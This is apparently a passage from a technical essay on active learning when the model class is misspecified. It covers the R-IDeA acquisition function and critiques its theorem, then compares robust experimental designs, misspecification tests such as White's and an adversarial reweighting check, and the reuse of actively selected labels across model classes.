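With unlimited data, the new bound is $16(0.01+0.015)=0.40$. The actual test error is 0.16, which is also the value of $C\varepsilon^2$.

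In the 2025 version, Tang and colleagues describe their result as a tighter form of the earlier bound. In this example, it is tighter than the finite-sample version of that bound, which approaches $3C\varepsilon^2=0.48$, but looser than $C\varepsilon^2$, which holds with unlimited data. It can also be looser than the finite-sample version, because it approaches $5C\varepsilon^2$ if $\hat f$ is too low by $\varepsilon$ wherever $f_p$ is too high by $\varepsilon$.

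The proof implies that a positive $\hat A$ is at most $20\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/(3n)$, so it shrinks to zero as labels accumulate. De-amplification in this sense may help a learner with few labels, but it can't remove the error that remains with unlimited data.

### The acquisition function, part by part

Tang and colleagues call their acquisition function R-IDeA, for representative, informative and de-amplifying. If $h$ is the list of inputs labelled so far, the score of a candidate $x$ is

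$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)\cdot\left(1-\lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{MMD}(h\cup\{x\},p)}{\mathrm{MMD}(h,p)}\right)\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{|\hat f(x)-g(x)|-\tau}{\kappa}\right).$$

The first factor is the expected information gain. Used alone, it gives ordinary Bayesian adaptive design, the method that Sloman and colleagues studied.

The second factor rewards inputs that make the sample more like the target distribution. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, a distance between two distributions that starts from the similarity of two inputs,

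$$k(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2},$$

which is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity between pairs within the sample, plus the average within the target, minus twice the average between the two. It is zero when the distributions are identical. For a uniform target from −4 to 4, a sample divided equally between the two ends has an MMD of about 0.69, while ten random inputs typically have about 0.27.

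Suppose one candidate would reduce the MMD by 10% and another by 5%. With $\lambda=1$, the factors are 0.1 and 0.05, so the first candidate gets twice the score if the other factors are equal. With $\lambda=0.25$, the factors are 0.775 and 0.7625, so they hardly affect the choice. Tang and colleagues call the method that uses only the first two factors R-I.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* objects that the second factor requires inputs from the target distribution. This limits an experimenter who doesn't know where the model will be used, but most active learners already have a pool of unlabelled target inputs.

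The third factor is meant to favour inputs where $(\hat f-f_p)(f_p-\mu)$ is large, that is, where the learner's error adds to that of the best-in-class predictor. Because $f_p$ is unknown, the learner trains a stand-in, $g$, with a loss that penalizes $g$ for predicting the labels poorly and for differing from $\hat f$ by less than $\tau$ at the labelled inputs. The factor is close to 1 where $g$ and $\hat f$ differ by much more than $\tau$, and close to 0 where they differ by much less.

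Tang and colleagues justify this with a theorem that if $\hat f$ and $f_p$ differ enough, their errors have the same sign. The proof drops the sign, and the theorem doesn't hold. For example, if the true value at some input is 0, the best-in-class predictor gives 0.1, and the learner gives −0.9, then the difference is ten times the misfit, but the errors have opposite signs. The third factor is therefore better understood as a measure of disagreement between two models, like the one Rahmati and colleagues proposed, and it doesn't single out the de-amplifying inputs.

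The constant $\tau$ controls how much this disagreement affects the score. Tang and colleagues fix $\kappa$ at 1. With $\tau=0.1$, the factor ranges from 0.48 to 1, so disagreement can roughly double a score at most. With $\tau=10$, each extra unit of disagreement multiplies the score by about 2.7 until the disagreement nears 10. Disagreement is measured in the units of the output, so recording a drug concentration on another scale could change which samples the learner takes unless $\tau$ and $\kappa$ change too.

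### A line with ten labels

The first test again fitted a line to a parabola, $1+2x-0.5x^2$, with a uniform target from −4 to 4 and little noise. Each method chose ten inputs in each of 20 runs. Ordinary active learning did worse than random sampling. R-I did better than both, and R-IDeA did best, with a sample less representative than R-I's. Replacing the stand-in with the true best line made little difference. When the learner had the correct quadratic class, all the methods had similar errors.

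The misspecification error here is about 5.7, and a learner that labelled only the two ends would approach an error of 34. A better choice of inputs could therefore reduce the error substantially, and a more representative sample is an obvious way to do this. Because the model is a line, its interaction on the target is zero for any sample, so R-IDeA's advantage over R-I in this test must come from a smaller estimation error rather than from errors that cancel on the target.

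Tang and colleagues also added a cubic term, $0.2x^3$, which raised the misspecification error to about 9.4. R-IDeA still did better than random sampling, but by a smaller margin, and at $\lambda=0.25$ both R-I and R-IDeA did worse.

### Locating two sound sources

In the second test, the learner takes 30 readings of sound intensity to work out the positions of two hidden sources. At position $x$, the expected reading is

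$$b+\sum_{k=1}^2\frac{\alpha}{m+\|\theta_k-x\|^2},$$

where $b$ is the background level, $\theta_k$ is the position of source $k$, $\alpha$ is its strength, and $m$ limits the reading close to a source. The learner estimates only the positions. It assumes a background of 0.1 and a strength of 1, but both are really 0.4. (It also assumes a value of $m$ that is four times too small.)

With a single source, the learner's model predicts a reading of 1.1 at a distance of 1 and 0.21 at a distance of 3, but the true values are 0.8 and 0.44. At the larger distance, the true value is more than twice the prediction, while the noise is only about 10%. Moving the assumed source farther away would correct the nearby prediction but make the distant one worse, so the estimated positions depend on where the learner takes its readings.

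Tang and colleagues measured prediction error at 200 positions spread uniformly over the area. R-I had lower error than ordinary active learning and a more representative sample. R-IDeA had the lowest error, even though its sample was the least representative. With ordinary active learning and R-I, the error rose slightly as readings accumulated, even as the samples became more representative. Tang and colleagues suspect that these methods chose amplifying inputs.

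### Timing blood samples

The third test concerns the concentration of a drug in the blood over the 24 hours after a dose. The learner takes one sample from each of ten patients in turn and chooses the time of each. The true curve is

$$\frac{D}{V}\cdot\frac{k_a}{k_a-k_e}\left(e^{-k_et}-e^{-k_at}\right),$$

with a dose $D$ of 400, an absorption rate $k_a$ of 1.5 per hour, an elimination rate $k_e$ of 0.15 and a volume $V$ of 15. The concentration starts at zero, peaks at about 20.6 after 1.7 hours and then declines.

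The misspecified learner assumes that the body absorbs 60% of the drug through a fast pathway and 40% through one that is four times slower. It can adjust the rates and the volume but not this split. It also assumes twice the true noise variance for a given concentration, and the true parameter values lie 1.3 to 1.8 standard deviations from the centre of its prior.

R-IDeA again had the lowest error and the least representative sample. It is less clear how wrong the learner's model was, because the published formula for the two pathways adds the exponentials where the true curve subtracts them. At the true parameter values, the formula gives a concentration of 71 at the moment of the dose, before any of the drug has reached the blood. This may be a misprint, but if the simulations used the formula as printed, they tested a much cruder error than a wrong assumption about absorption.

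### Is a representative sample the right goal?

R-I outperformed ordinary active learning by choosing a more representative sample. R-IDeA chose a less representative sample than R-I and still outperformed it. So a representative sample is a useful safeguard, but it isn't necessary for a good fit.

The example of the line and the parabola shows why. On the range from −4 to 4, the moment-matching design puts its labels at −2.31 and 2.31. This design gives the best line, but its MMD is 0.43, compared with 0.27 for ten random inputs. The MMD includes every difference between two distributions, even those that don't affect the fit. A learner can ignore those differences only with some information about the misfit, such as the degree of the true polynomial.

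Tang and colleagues conclude that R-IDeA did well because it chose de-amplifying inputs. Their experiment with sound sources casts doubt on this, because R-IDeA still had the lowest error and reached it fastest when they gave the learner the correct background level and strength. A correct class has no misspecification error to de-amplify. They note that ordinary active learning did no better than random sampling in that test, perhaps because its estimates of information gain were poor in a problem with several unknown coordinates. Querying where two models disagree could compensate for poor estimates whether or not the class is correct. One could test the explanation directly by calculating the interaction for each method, since the truth is known in a simulation.

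The results also depend heavily on the tuning constants.

| $\lambda$ | R-IDeA on sound sources | R-IDeA on drug concentrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Better than R-I | Worse than R-I and random sampling |
| 0.5 | Better than R-I | Better than R-I only at $\tau=0.5$ |
| 1 | Better than ordinary active learning, worse than random sampling | Better than R-I and random sampling |

The setting that worked best for the drug did worse than random sampling on the sound sources, and the setting with the least weight on representativeness failed for the drug. The best value of $\tau$ also varied, from 0.5 for the polynomial to 10 for the drug at $\lambda=1$. Tang and colleagues compared the settings by their errors at test inputs, which in practice would require collecting the labels that active learning is meant to save. They leave automatic tuning to future work.

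Tang and colleagues also leave open how tight their bound is. In the example with two predictors, the bound is 0.40 and the actual error is 0.16. In the experiments, with only ten sampling times in 24 hours, $C$ is infinite, and so is the bound. They accept that $C$ may not be a suitable measure of the shift in such cases. The bound may have helped them decide what to look for in a design, but it doesn't predict the experimental results.

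In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) included R-IDeA in a different drug experiment, with five sampling times. They tried two forms of misspecification, a wrong noise distribution and a 50% chance that a measurement was an outlier. In both, R-IDeA's error was so much higher than the other methods' that they left R-IDeA off the main graph, even though two of them were among its three authors. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because there the model was wrong about the curve and here it was wrong about the noise, but a practitioner seldom knows in advance which will be wrong.

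### Other designs that allow for a wrong model

More information is not always better when the model is wrong. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* shows that the designs an experimenter ranks as most informative can amplify bias and lead to confident but incorrect conclusions. Blackwell monotonicity, a basic principle for comparing experiments, implies that an experiment is at least as useful as one that reveals only part of its results. The paper shows that this principle fails under misspecification.

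For example, a learner might fit a line to the parabola $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1. With many labels at 0.211 and 0.789, it finds the best line, which has a mean squared error of 1/180. If it adds an equal number of labels at 0 and 1, the error more than doubles, to 1/80. The remedies differ mainly in which part of the model they assume to be wrong.

**Minimax designs** allow for a wrong curve. Nie and colleagues assume that the truth is the best-in-class predictor plus a misfit of limited average size, and they look for the sampling distribution with the lowest error under the worst such misfit. They fit the model with importance weights, which leaves only label noise and the variation that the misfit causes from sample to sample. The worst misfit is concentrated where

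$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\phi(x)^\top U^{-1}\phi(x)$$

is largest, where $U$ is again the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over the target. Protecting only against this misfit leads to sampling in proportion to $\phi(x)^\top U^{-1}\phi(x)$, known as the leverage, which makes the expression equal everywhere. It is the rule of Sugiyama and Nakajima with an exponent of 1 instead of ½.

When the model is a line and the target distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the learner then samples the ends four times as densely as the middle. The expression is 2 at every input, while under random sampling it reaches 4 at the ends. The variance from label noise is the same as under random sampling, so in this case the protection does not reduce precision.

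Nie and colleagues tested their design on 500 simulated populations, each with 1,000 inputs, a few of them extreme. The true function was quadratic, and the learner fitted a line to 100 labels. When the misfit was as large as the noise, the average squared error was 1.08 with their design and 3.43 with random sampling.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of test inputs. Noise and misfit each had a variance of 1, so no line could have an expected error much below 2 on the whole population. But Nie and colleagues measured the error only on unlabelled inputs, and leverage sampling had already labelled many of the extreme inputs where the misfit was largest. This measure is reasonable for a town that doesn't need estimates for houses it has already valued, but not for a model that will later have to predict cases similar to the labelled ones.

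Their eight benchmark datasets are less affected because the learner labelled only 200 of 8,192 inputs. On these datasets, the same design reduced the error of a 45-term model by 1% to 22%.

**Generalised Bayesian inference** addresses outliers and wrong assumptions about noise. Barlas and colleagues replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function $\ell$, so that the updated distribution is proportional to

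$$p(\theta)\,e^{-\omega\,\ell(\theta;x,y)},$$

where $\omega$ sets how quickly the learner changes its mind. Their preferred loss gives less weight to outcomes far from what the learner expects. An outcome three times as far from the expected value as a chosen scale gets about a third of the full weight. The same loss enters the acquisition function, so the learner also pays less attention to outcomes it would distrust when it estimates how informative an input will be.

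In the drug experiment, this method usually predicted best when there were outliers or the noise distribution was wrong. It also did better than the same robust update with ordinary information gain, so the new acquisition function contributed to the result. When the model was correct, ordinary Bayesian design did better because the robust learner updated too slowly.

This protection could do harm when the curve is wrong. If a learner fits a line through the two ends of a parabola, labels from the middle look like outliers. A method that discounts surprising labels would then discount the evidence that the line is wrong.

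**Flexible extensions** enlarge the model class instead. *Improving robustness to model misspecification in Bayesian experimental design* (Forster, Ivanova and Rainforth, 2025) adds an expressive component, such as a Gaussian process, to the experimenter's model, according to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*.

A simple version shows how this changes the choice of inputs. Let the learner on the interval from 0 to 1 fit a line plus $c(x^2-x)$, with a prior variance $v$ for $c$. Labels at the ends say nothing about $c$, because the extra term is zero there. At the midpoint, it contributes $v/16$ to the predictive variance, and no number of labels at the ends will reduce this. After $n$ labels at the ends, the variance is $2\sigma^2/n$ there and $\sigma^2/n+v/16$ in the middle. The learner therefore moves to the midpoint once

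$$n>\frac{16\sigma^2}{v},$$

which means after 16 labels if both variances are 1. The extension only works if its prior allows for the misfit. With $v=0.01$, the learner would spend 1,600 labels at the ends first.

**Maximin Bayesian design** allows for errors anywhere in the model, within a limit. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, the experimenter chooses a distribution of inputs, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the joint distribution of parameters and outcomes that makes the experiment least informative. The opponent's choice must stay within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of the experimenter's model. The best response is to update beliefs by

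$$p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,x)^\alpha,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that every label counts as a fraction of an observation. A larger divergence limit means a smaller $\alpha$. The acquisition function changes too. For $\alpha$ close to 1, it is roughly the expected information gain minus a penalty for inputs whose gain varies a lot from one outcome to another.

In one test, the learner fitted a line and assumed normal noise, but the real noise produced more extreme values. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimated parameters over 10,000 simulated experiments.

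| $\alpha$ | Random inputs | Chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Bayesian design) | 0.682 | 0.257 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 |

The smaller $\alpha$ greatly reduced the error with random inputs, but by only 4% with chosen ones. Ordinary active selection had already brought most of the benefit, even though the model was misspecified. This fits the earlier results for least squares, since the average outcome was linear in the input.

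Barlas and colleagues' acquisition function can lead to quite different designs. In a simulated trial with 100 participants and two groups, both methods used an $\alpha$ of 0.147, but the maximin method put all the participants in one group, while the generalised Bayesian method split them 39 to 61. Their errors were similar, at 0.071 and 0.076 respectively, compared with 0.106 for ordinary Bayesian design. Testing only one group was less risky in this simulation because it drew both groups' true success rates from the learner's own prior. If the prior for the untested group had been wrong, the learner would have had no data to correct it.

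## Learning when the true generator is unknown

The safeguards described so far work best for someone who already knows how the model is wrong. A learner without that knowledge can look for signs of misfit in the labels it has collected, but a sample chosen to suit the wrong model may contain none.

### Labels that fit the wrong model

When a learner fits a line to labels of $x^2$ taken only at 0 and 1, the residuals are only label noise, and even a thousand more labels at those two points would not reveal the curve.

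The usual test for misfit compares two estimates of the noise. The first comes from the variation among repeated labels at the same input and doesn't depend on the model. The documentation of the statistics program JMP calls this estimate pure error. The second comes from the scatter of the labels around the fitted curve. If the scatter is much larger than the pure error, the curve misses the average labels at the inputs. The test requires more distinct inputs than the model has coefficients, so a line fitted at two inputs can't be tested. The D-optimal design for a polynomial of degree $d$ has the same problem, because it uses $d+1$ inputs and the polynomial has $d+1$ coefficients.

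A quadratic learner, for example, takes its labels at 0, 1/2 and 1. Labels at three points can show that a line is misspecified, but a quadratic can fit any three values exactly. If the truth is $x^3$, the labels average 0, 1/8 and 1, and $\frac32x^2-\frac12x$ passes through all three. With unlimited labels, the learner's squared error is 1/840, more than three times the best quadratic's 1/2800, even though its average residual is zero at each labeled point.

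A few labels at 1/2 may be enough to show that a line is the wrong model. The line through the ends predicts 0.5 there, but the true value is 0.25. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.1$, the average of four labels at the midpoint has a standard error of 0.05, so the gap is five standard errors. With $\sigma=1$ the gap is only half a standard error, too small to distinguish from noise with four labels. Detecting the gap with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about $126\sigma^2$ labels at the midpoint, assuming the learner knows the noise level and has many labels at the ends. That is 2 labels for $\sigma=0.1$, 8 for $\sigma=0.25$ and 126 for $\sigma=1$.

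Industrial experimenters do this routinely. Minitab, another statistics program, can add centre points to a design whose other runs all sit at the corners of the range. A difference between the average response at the centre and at the corners indicates curvature. According to JMP's documentation, centre points do not identify which input is responsible. Opposite curvatures in two inputs can also cancel, so if the true function is $x_1^2-x_2^2$, the average response is the same at the centre and at the corners.

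Labels placed at the midpoint to test the line also improve it. If half of all labels go to 1/2 and a quarter to each end, the amplification falls from 1/36 to 1/576, because the variance of the labelled inputs drops from 1/4 to 1/8, much closer to the target's 1/12. This allocation is also the most efficient for detecting a parabola, but it needs about $500\sigma^2$ labels for an 80% chance of success. The misfit makes the endpoint design lose its advantage over the moment-matched one at $24\sigma^2$ labels, long before the test can reliably detect the curve. With that many labels, the test would find the curve only 9% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

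### Refitting with different weights

Halbert White's test from 1981 works for samples that cover the whole range, and the user doesn't have to guess the shape of the misfit. White (1980), in *Nonlinear Regression on Cross-Section Data*, had already studied weighted least squares together with a test for misspecification. The 1981 test, as mentioned earlier, compares a weighted fit with an unweighted one. The weights may depend only on the input, and the question is whether the two sets of estimates differ by more than chance. Bierens (1987), in *Tests for model misspecification*, gives the statistic as

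$$W=n\,(\hat\theta-\hat\theta_w)^\top\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\,(\hat\theta-\hat\theta_w),$$

where $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\theta_w$ are the two estimates and $\hat\Omega/n$ is the estimated covariance of their difference. If the model is correct, $W$ follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are parameters. If the two estimates converge to different values, $W$ grows without limit.

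Suppose we fit a line to noisy labels of $x^2$, with inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and weight each label by $2x$. The unweighted line approaches $x-\frac16$ and the weighted one approaches $1.2x-0.3$. With these weights, the two fits always cross at the weighted mean of the inputs, here 2/3, so all the evidence against the line is in the difference between their slopes. That difference approaches 0.2, and its estimate from $n$ labels has variance $7.2\,\sigma^2/n$ if the noise has constant standard deviation $\sigma$. With 200 labels and $\sigma=0.5$, the standard error is 0.095, and the test has a slightly better than even chance of rejecting the line.

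With these weights, White's test is equivalent to testing whether an $x^2$ term would improve the fit. It needs about $1{,}400\sigma^2$ random labels for an 80% chance of rejecting the linear model, nearly three times as many as when half of the labels are at the centre. The test doesn't work on labels from only the two ends, because the fitted line passes through the average label at each end under any positive weights. Sloman and colleagues advise users of adaptive designs to apply existing tests for misspecification, but a linear learner like theirs would have to run such a test on a different sample.

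The test's power also depends on the choice of weights. Bierens gives an example in which the truth is $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ plus noise, with both inputs drawn from standard normal distributions, while the model has only the first two terms. The missing term has the same variance as the noise. With weights $x_1^2+x_2^2$, the weighted and unweighted fits both still approach coefficients of 1 and 1, so the test has no power. Weights that grow with $x_1$ would detect the missing term. If they shift the mean of $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and leave the input distribution otherwise unchanged, the coefficient of $x_2$ rises from 1 to 2.

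Buja and colleagues extend the idea to any type of regression and turn it into a diagnostic plot. They shift the weight gradually along one input and plot how a coefficient changes. One example uses counts of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts. For the parabola, the slope would climb from near 0 to near 2 as the weight moved from left to right, so the user could see both that the model is missing something and what to add.

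They also caution that all real models are misspecified to varying degrees. In *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of White's 1994 book on misspecification, Shalizi allows that some statistician may once have written down a completely correct parametric model, but thinks it would be stupid to assume that this is common. A good test will therefore reject almost every model, given enough data. A learner needs a test of whether the misfit matters for the inputs it will face.

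### A game against an adversary

Wen and colleagues' 2014 analysis of this question starts with three illustrations of a straight line fitted to inputs between −1.5 and 2.5. In one, the true function is a cubic that no line fits well across the whole interval, though a line can fit it closely between −0.5 and 0.5. For the cubic $x^3-x+1$, which they use in simulations, the best line has a slope of about 2.15 on the whole interval and −0.85 on the short one, so a line fitted on one interval would have the wrong sign of slope for the other. Weighting could help a great deal here.

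In another picture, the best line is close to the truth everywhere, which is the harmless case described earlier. In the last, the truth is a line except at a single input. Wen and colleagues give the example of a cancer patient whose tumour disappeared on its own. The line predicts well unless the target distribution concentrates on that input, and prior knowledge can often rule this out. This is less reassuring for an active learner, which could create a harmful training sample itself by repeatedly requesting labels at that input.

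The three cases differ in how much a change of inputs could hurt. A predictor that is best at every single input would be safe against any change, but Wen and colleagues consider this condition almost never true of real data. They replace it with a game. The learner picks parameters $\theta$, and an adversary then picks weights to make the learner's loss as large as possible:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{w}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

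The weights must average 1, and the adversary can only build them from a fixed set of non-negative pieces with limited coefficients. The user chooses pieces that represent plausible changes, such as groups defined by sex or age range, or smooth bumps centred on the training inputs. The full version also includes the usual penalty against overfitting. For common losses and linear models, the game is a convex problem that standard methods can solve.

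The game leads to a check:

1. Fit the model in the ordinary way, without weights.
2. Fit a robust version by solving the game.
3. On held-out labels, let the adversary choose the worst weights for each of the two.
4. Compare the two worst-case losses.

If some model in the class is best under every weighting the adversary can choose, then under mild conditions the ordinary fit is too. Its worst-case loss then equals that of the robust fit. A clear gap between the two losses therefore proves that no such model exists and that weighting could help if the inputs change.

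Equal losses for the ordinary and robust fits prove much less than a gap would. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this, but call the exceptions contrived and report that they never met one. The parabola is an exception when the adversary can only shift weight between the lower and upper halves of the interval from 0 to 1. The ordinary line $x-\frac16$ has an average squared error of 1/180 on each half, so no shift changes its loss, and the robust fit can't do better. The check therefore finds no gap, even though the best line for the upper half alone has a slope of 1.5 and one sixteenth of the error. It also finds no gap with three equal groups. With four, it does find one, because the adversary can concentrate on the two outer quarters. The worst-case errors are then 0.0069 for the ordinary line and 0.0057 for the robust one, before label noise.

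### Results on benchmark and cancer data

Wen and colleagues applied the check to eight classification datasets from the public UCI repository and to two regression problems. One regression problem, Auto-mpg, concerns the fuel consumption of cars and has records from three cities, so they could train on one city and test on another. The other was to predict the survival time of 1,523 cancer patients from 40 features. The adversary used bumps of medium width. The table gives the worst-case losses that Wen and colleagues report for a linear model and a flexible model with a Gaussian kernel.

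| Data | Linear, ordinary | Linear, robust | Flexible, ordinary | Flexible, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 1.31 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Auto-mpg, city 1 to city 2 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Auto-mpg, city 1 to city 3 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Cancer survival | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

With the linear model, the first three rows show a statistically significant gap, but the cancer data and the seven other UCI datasets do not. With the flexible model, all the significant gaps disappear. Wen and colleagues suggest revising the model class as an alternative to weighting.

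The Auto-mpg rows support this well because the losses themselves fell. The liver data are less convincing because the standard deviation of the ordinary fit's loss across the ten runs rose from 0.17 to 0.51. The gap may have lost its significance mostly because the flexible model's results varied so much.

They then changed the inputs and compared ordinary training with four weighting methods. On Auto-mpg, weighting cut the test loss from 0.45 to 0.32–0.35 for one pair of cities and from 0.41 to 0.21–0.25 for the other. On the liver data, the best method cut it from 0.79 to 0.72. For the cancer patients, changing the balance of men and women or of disease stages made little difference, and the best weighting method reduced the loss by at most 1%. On the UCI breast cancer dataset, one method increased the loss by 16%.

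The check therefore predicted where weighting would help, with a possible exception. It had found no gap on Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements, but one weighting method reduced the loss there by 8.5%, as much as the best method did on the liver data. The other three reduced it by between 0.6% and 4%. Auto-mpg is the strongest evidence, because its shift was already present in the data. For the classification datasets, Wen and colleagues built the shifted test sets by favouring points that an adversary had weighted heavily, so those tests were not independent of the method.

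The result also depends on how strong an adversary the user allows. According to the paper, every dataset would pass with a weak enough adversary and fail with a strong enough one. Active learning adds another problem, because the adversary can only reweight labelled points. If those points all sit at the two ends, the line fits the average at each end and the adversary can exploit only noise. The gaps above came from datasets with 345 and 392 labelled examples, more than the 200 house valuations the town could afford.

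### What protection costs

A learner can set aside some labels at random inputs and use them only for testing. These labels test the trained model, which is easier than testing the class. The line learned from the two ends is too high by 1/6 on average over the target, and about $283\sigma^2$ random labels give an 80% chance of detecting that, a fifth of what White's test needs to reject lines altogether. With $\sigma=0.25$, this comes to about 20 labels, a tenth of the town's budget. (The average alone would miss a line with the right height and the wrong slope, so one should also check whether the residuals follow a trend.)

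With $\sigma=1$ the test takes 284 labels, which makes it hardly worth running, because a line trained on 72 random labels already has a lower expected error than one trained on unlimited labels from the ends. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, make the same objection for text, arguing that finding out whether active learning worked takes a fairly large random sample, which defeats its purpose. They add that early success doesn't guarantee later success.

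Farquhar and colleagues' weights can be used to estimate a model's loss from actively chosen labels. But the estimate is unbiased only if the model didn't train on those labels, so even this approach requires setting some labels aside.

Instead of testing, one can spread the labels out or fit a richer class from the start. The table compares these options on the interval from 0 to 1. The second column shows how many labels each option needs, relative to the endpoint design, for the same average variance if the true function is a line. The last column shows how many it needs for an 80% chance of detecting the parabola.

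| Option | Labels needed if the truth is a line | Lasting error if the truth is $x^2$ | Labels to detect the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, labels at the ends | 1 | 0.033 | Impossible |
| Line, half of the labels at 1/2 | 1.25 | 0.007 | $500\sigma^2$ |
| Line, random labels | 1.5 | 0.006 | $1{,}400\sigma^2$ |
| Quadratic, a third each at 0, 1/2 and 1 | 1.8 | 0 | $570\sigma^2$ |

Putting half of the labels at the centre takes 25% more labels but removes 94% of the amplification, whether or not the learner ever detects the curve. However, this design suits a true function with a single bend. A wave such as $\sin(2\pi x)$ is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1, so neither this design nor the one for the quadratic would show any trace of it. Labels at random points would reveal it, but more of them are needed.

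The richer class needs 80% more labels if it turns out to be unnecessary. If the true function is $x^2$, the richer class beats the endpoint line after only $32\sigma^2$ labels. The number of extra labels needed rises quickly with the number of inputs. A linear function of ten inputs has 11 coefficients and a full quadratic has 66, so under random sampling the quadratic needs about six times as many labels for the same variance. This need for more labels may explain the flexible model's erratic losses in the liver data. Flexible models also tend to lack the interpretable parameters that many experimenters want.

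To combine flexibility with interpretable parameters, Sloman and colleagues suggest alternating between a flexible model and a simple, interpretable one. The experimenter sets aside resources for several experiments, explores with the flexible model, inspects the results, revises the simple model and collects more data. Sloman and colleagues also recommend adding exploratory trials to the adaptive ones.

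Labels from one round can be useful in the next. A learner with 200 labels at the ends that switches to a quadratic needs only 100 more at the midpoint to have the D-optimal design for 300 labels. But the first 200 labels give it no reason to switch. Exploratory trials therefore have to be planned in advance, because a learner that waits for evidence of misspecification before exploring may never explore. The existing labels are less well placed for a further switch to a cubic, whose D-optimal inputs are 0, 0.276, 0.724 and 1 and don't include the midpoint.

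Repeated checks also produce false alarms. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of rejecting a correct class at least once. That may be acceptable, because more labels make up for an unnecessary term but not for a missing one, so it makes sense to use a looser threshold than scientists use for publishing a discovery. At the 20% level, the most efficient design detects the parabola with about $290\sigma^2$ labels, instead of $500\sigma^2$ at the 5% level.

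### Labels that outlive their model

Revising the model means training a new one on labeled examples that the old one chose. The same happens when a better type of model becomes available, because datasets are expensive and people keep them. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) quotes a warning from Settles's 2009 survey of active learning that an actively chosen training set is tied to the class of model that chose it and may be less useful to another class.

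In the parabola example, the labels chosen for fitting a line are all at 0 and 1. They can't determine a quadratic, because infinitely many quadratics pass through the average labels at those two points. But a line fitted to the labels chosen for a quadratic has a lasting error of 1/80, compared with 1/30 when it is fitted to the labels chosen for a line. This suggests selecting data with the richest model class that anyone might later want to fit.

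Lowell and colleagues tested reuse on four sets of real documents, including film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. They used three types of model: a support vector machine based on word frequencies, a convolutional neural network and a recurrent one. Each model started with labels for the same random 2.5% of the pool, then chose more documents to label until it had 20%. They then trained every model on every model's selection and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

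Models trained on their own selections beat random sampling in 60.9% of the reported comparisons, but those trained on another model's selection did so in only 37.5%. When trained on a fifth of the film reviews, the recurrent network reached an accuracy of 67.2% if the reviews were chosen at random, 67.0% if it chose them itself and 65.1% if the support vector machine chose them. In the worst case, the convolutional network scored 65.2% after training on customer reviews chosen by a committee of recurrent networks, compared with 74.1% after training on random ones. The recurrent network itself also did worse with that committee's selection than with random data, so the selection was already poor, and the loss in accuracy was larger when a different model reused it.

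These experiments don't support the rule about the richest class. When the support vector machine was trained on a fifth of the pool, selected by the convolutional network's uncertainty, it did better than with random sampling on only one of the four datasets. Word frequencies and a convolutional network represent text differently, and neither class contains the other the way the quadratics contain the lines.

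Reuse worked better for finding names of people, places and organisations in text. Both a classical sequence model and a neural network generally did better when trained on the other's selection than on random sentences. On a large collection of news, conversation and web text, the classical model reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 75.4 when trained on the neural network's selection, 75.5 on its own and 73.8 on random data. Lowell and colleagues didn't test whether any of the models were misspecified, so their results show that selections can be specific to a model, but not why.

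Training one model on data selected by another seems to work better with newer language models. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) concludes that such reuse is generally reasonable between pretrained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, although on most datasets it works for some combinations of models and fails for others. The paper measures how much two models differ in the order in which they select data and links this difference to whether reuse succeeds. Pretrained transformers resemble one another more than a support vector machine resembles a recurrent network, which would explain the better results.

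Researchers have also begun to plan for reuse by having a small model, which needs less compute, choose the examples to label for a large one. *σTransfer* (2026) tests this on images of digits and clothing, with networks that differ only in width. A network 128 units wide and one 4,096 units wide each select a set of examples, and the wider network is then trained separately on each set. Because the final model is the same, the difference between the two results isolates the effect of which network chose the examples. Lowell and colleagues' comparisons with random data could not isolate this effect by themselves.

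A team that expects its labels to be used with later models can store the probability with which it selected each example. Importance weights depend on those probabilities and on the pool, not on the model, so a later user can apply them to any model class. This requires no extra labels, but the selection must be partly random. Lowell and colleagues' learners always took the highest-scoring documents, so this correction would not work for their selections. Their random starting labels don't have this problem, but there are few of them. The film reviews had about 213, and an accuracy measured on 213 documents has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences in the experiment.
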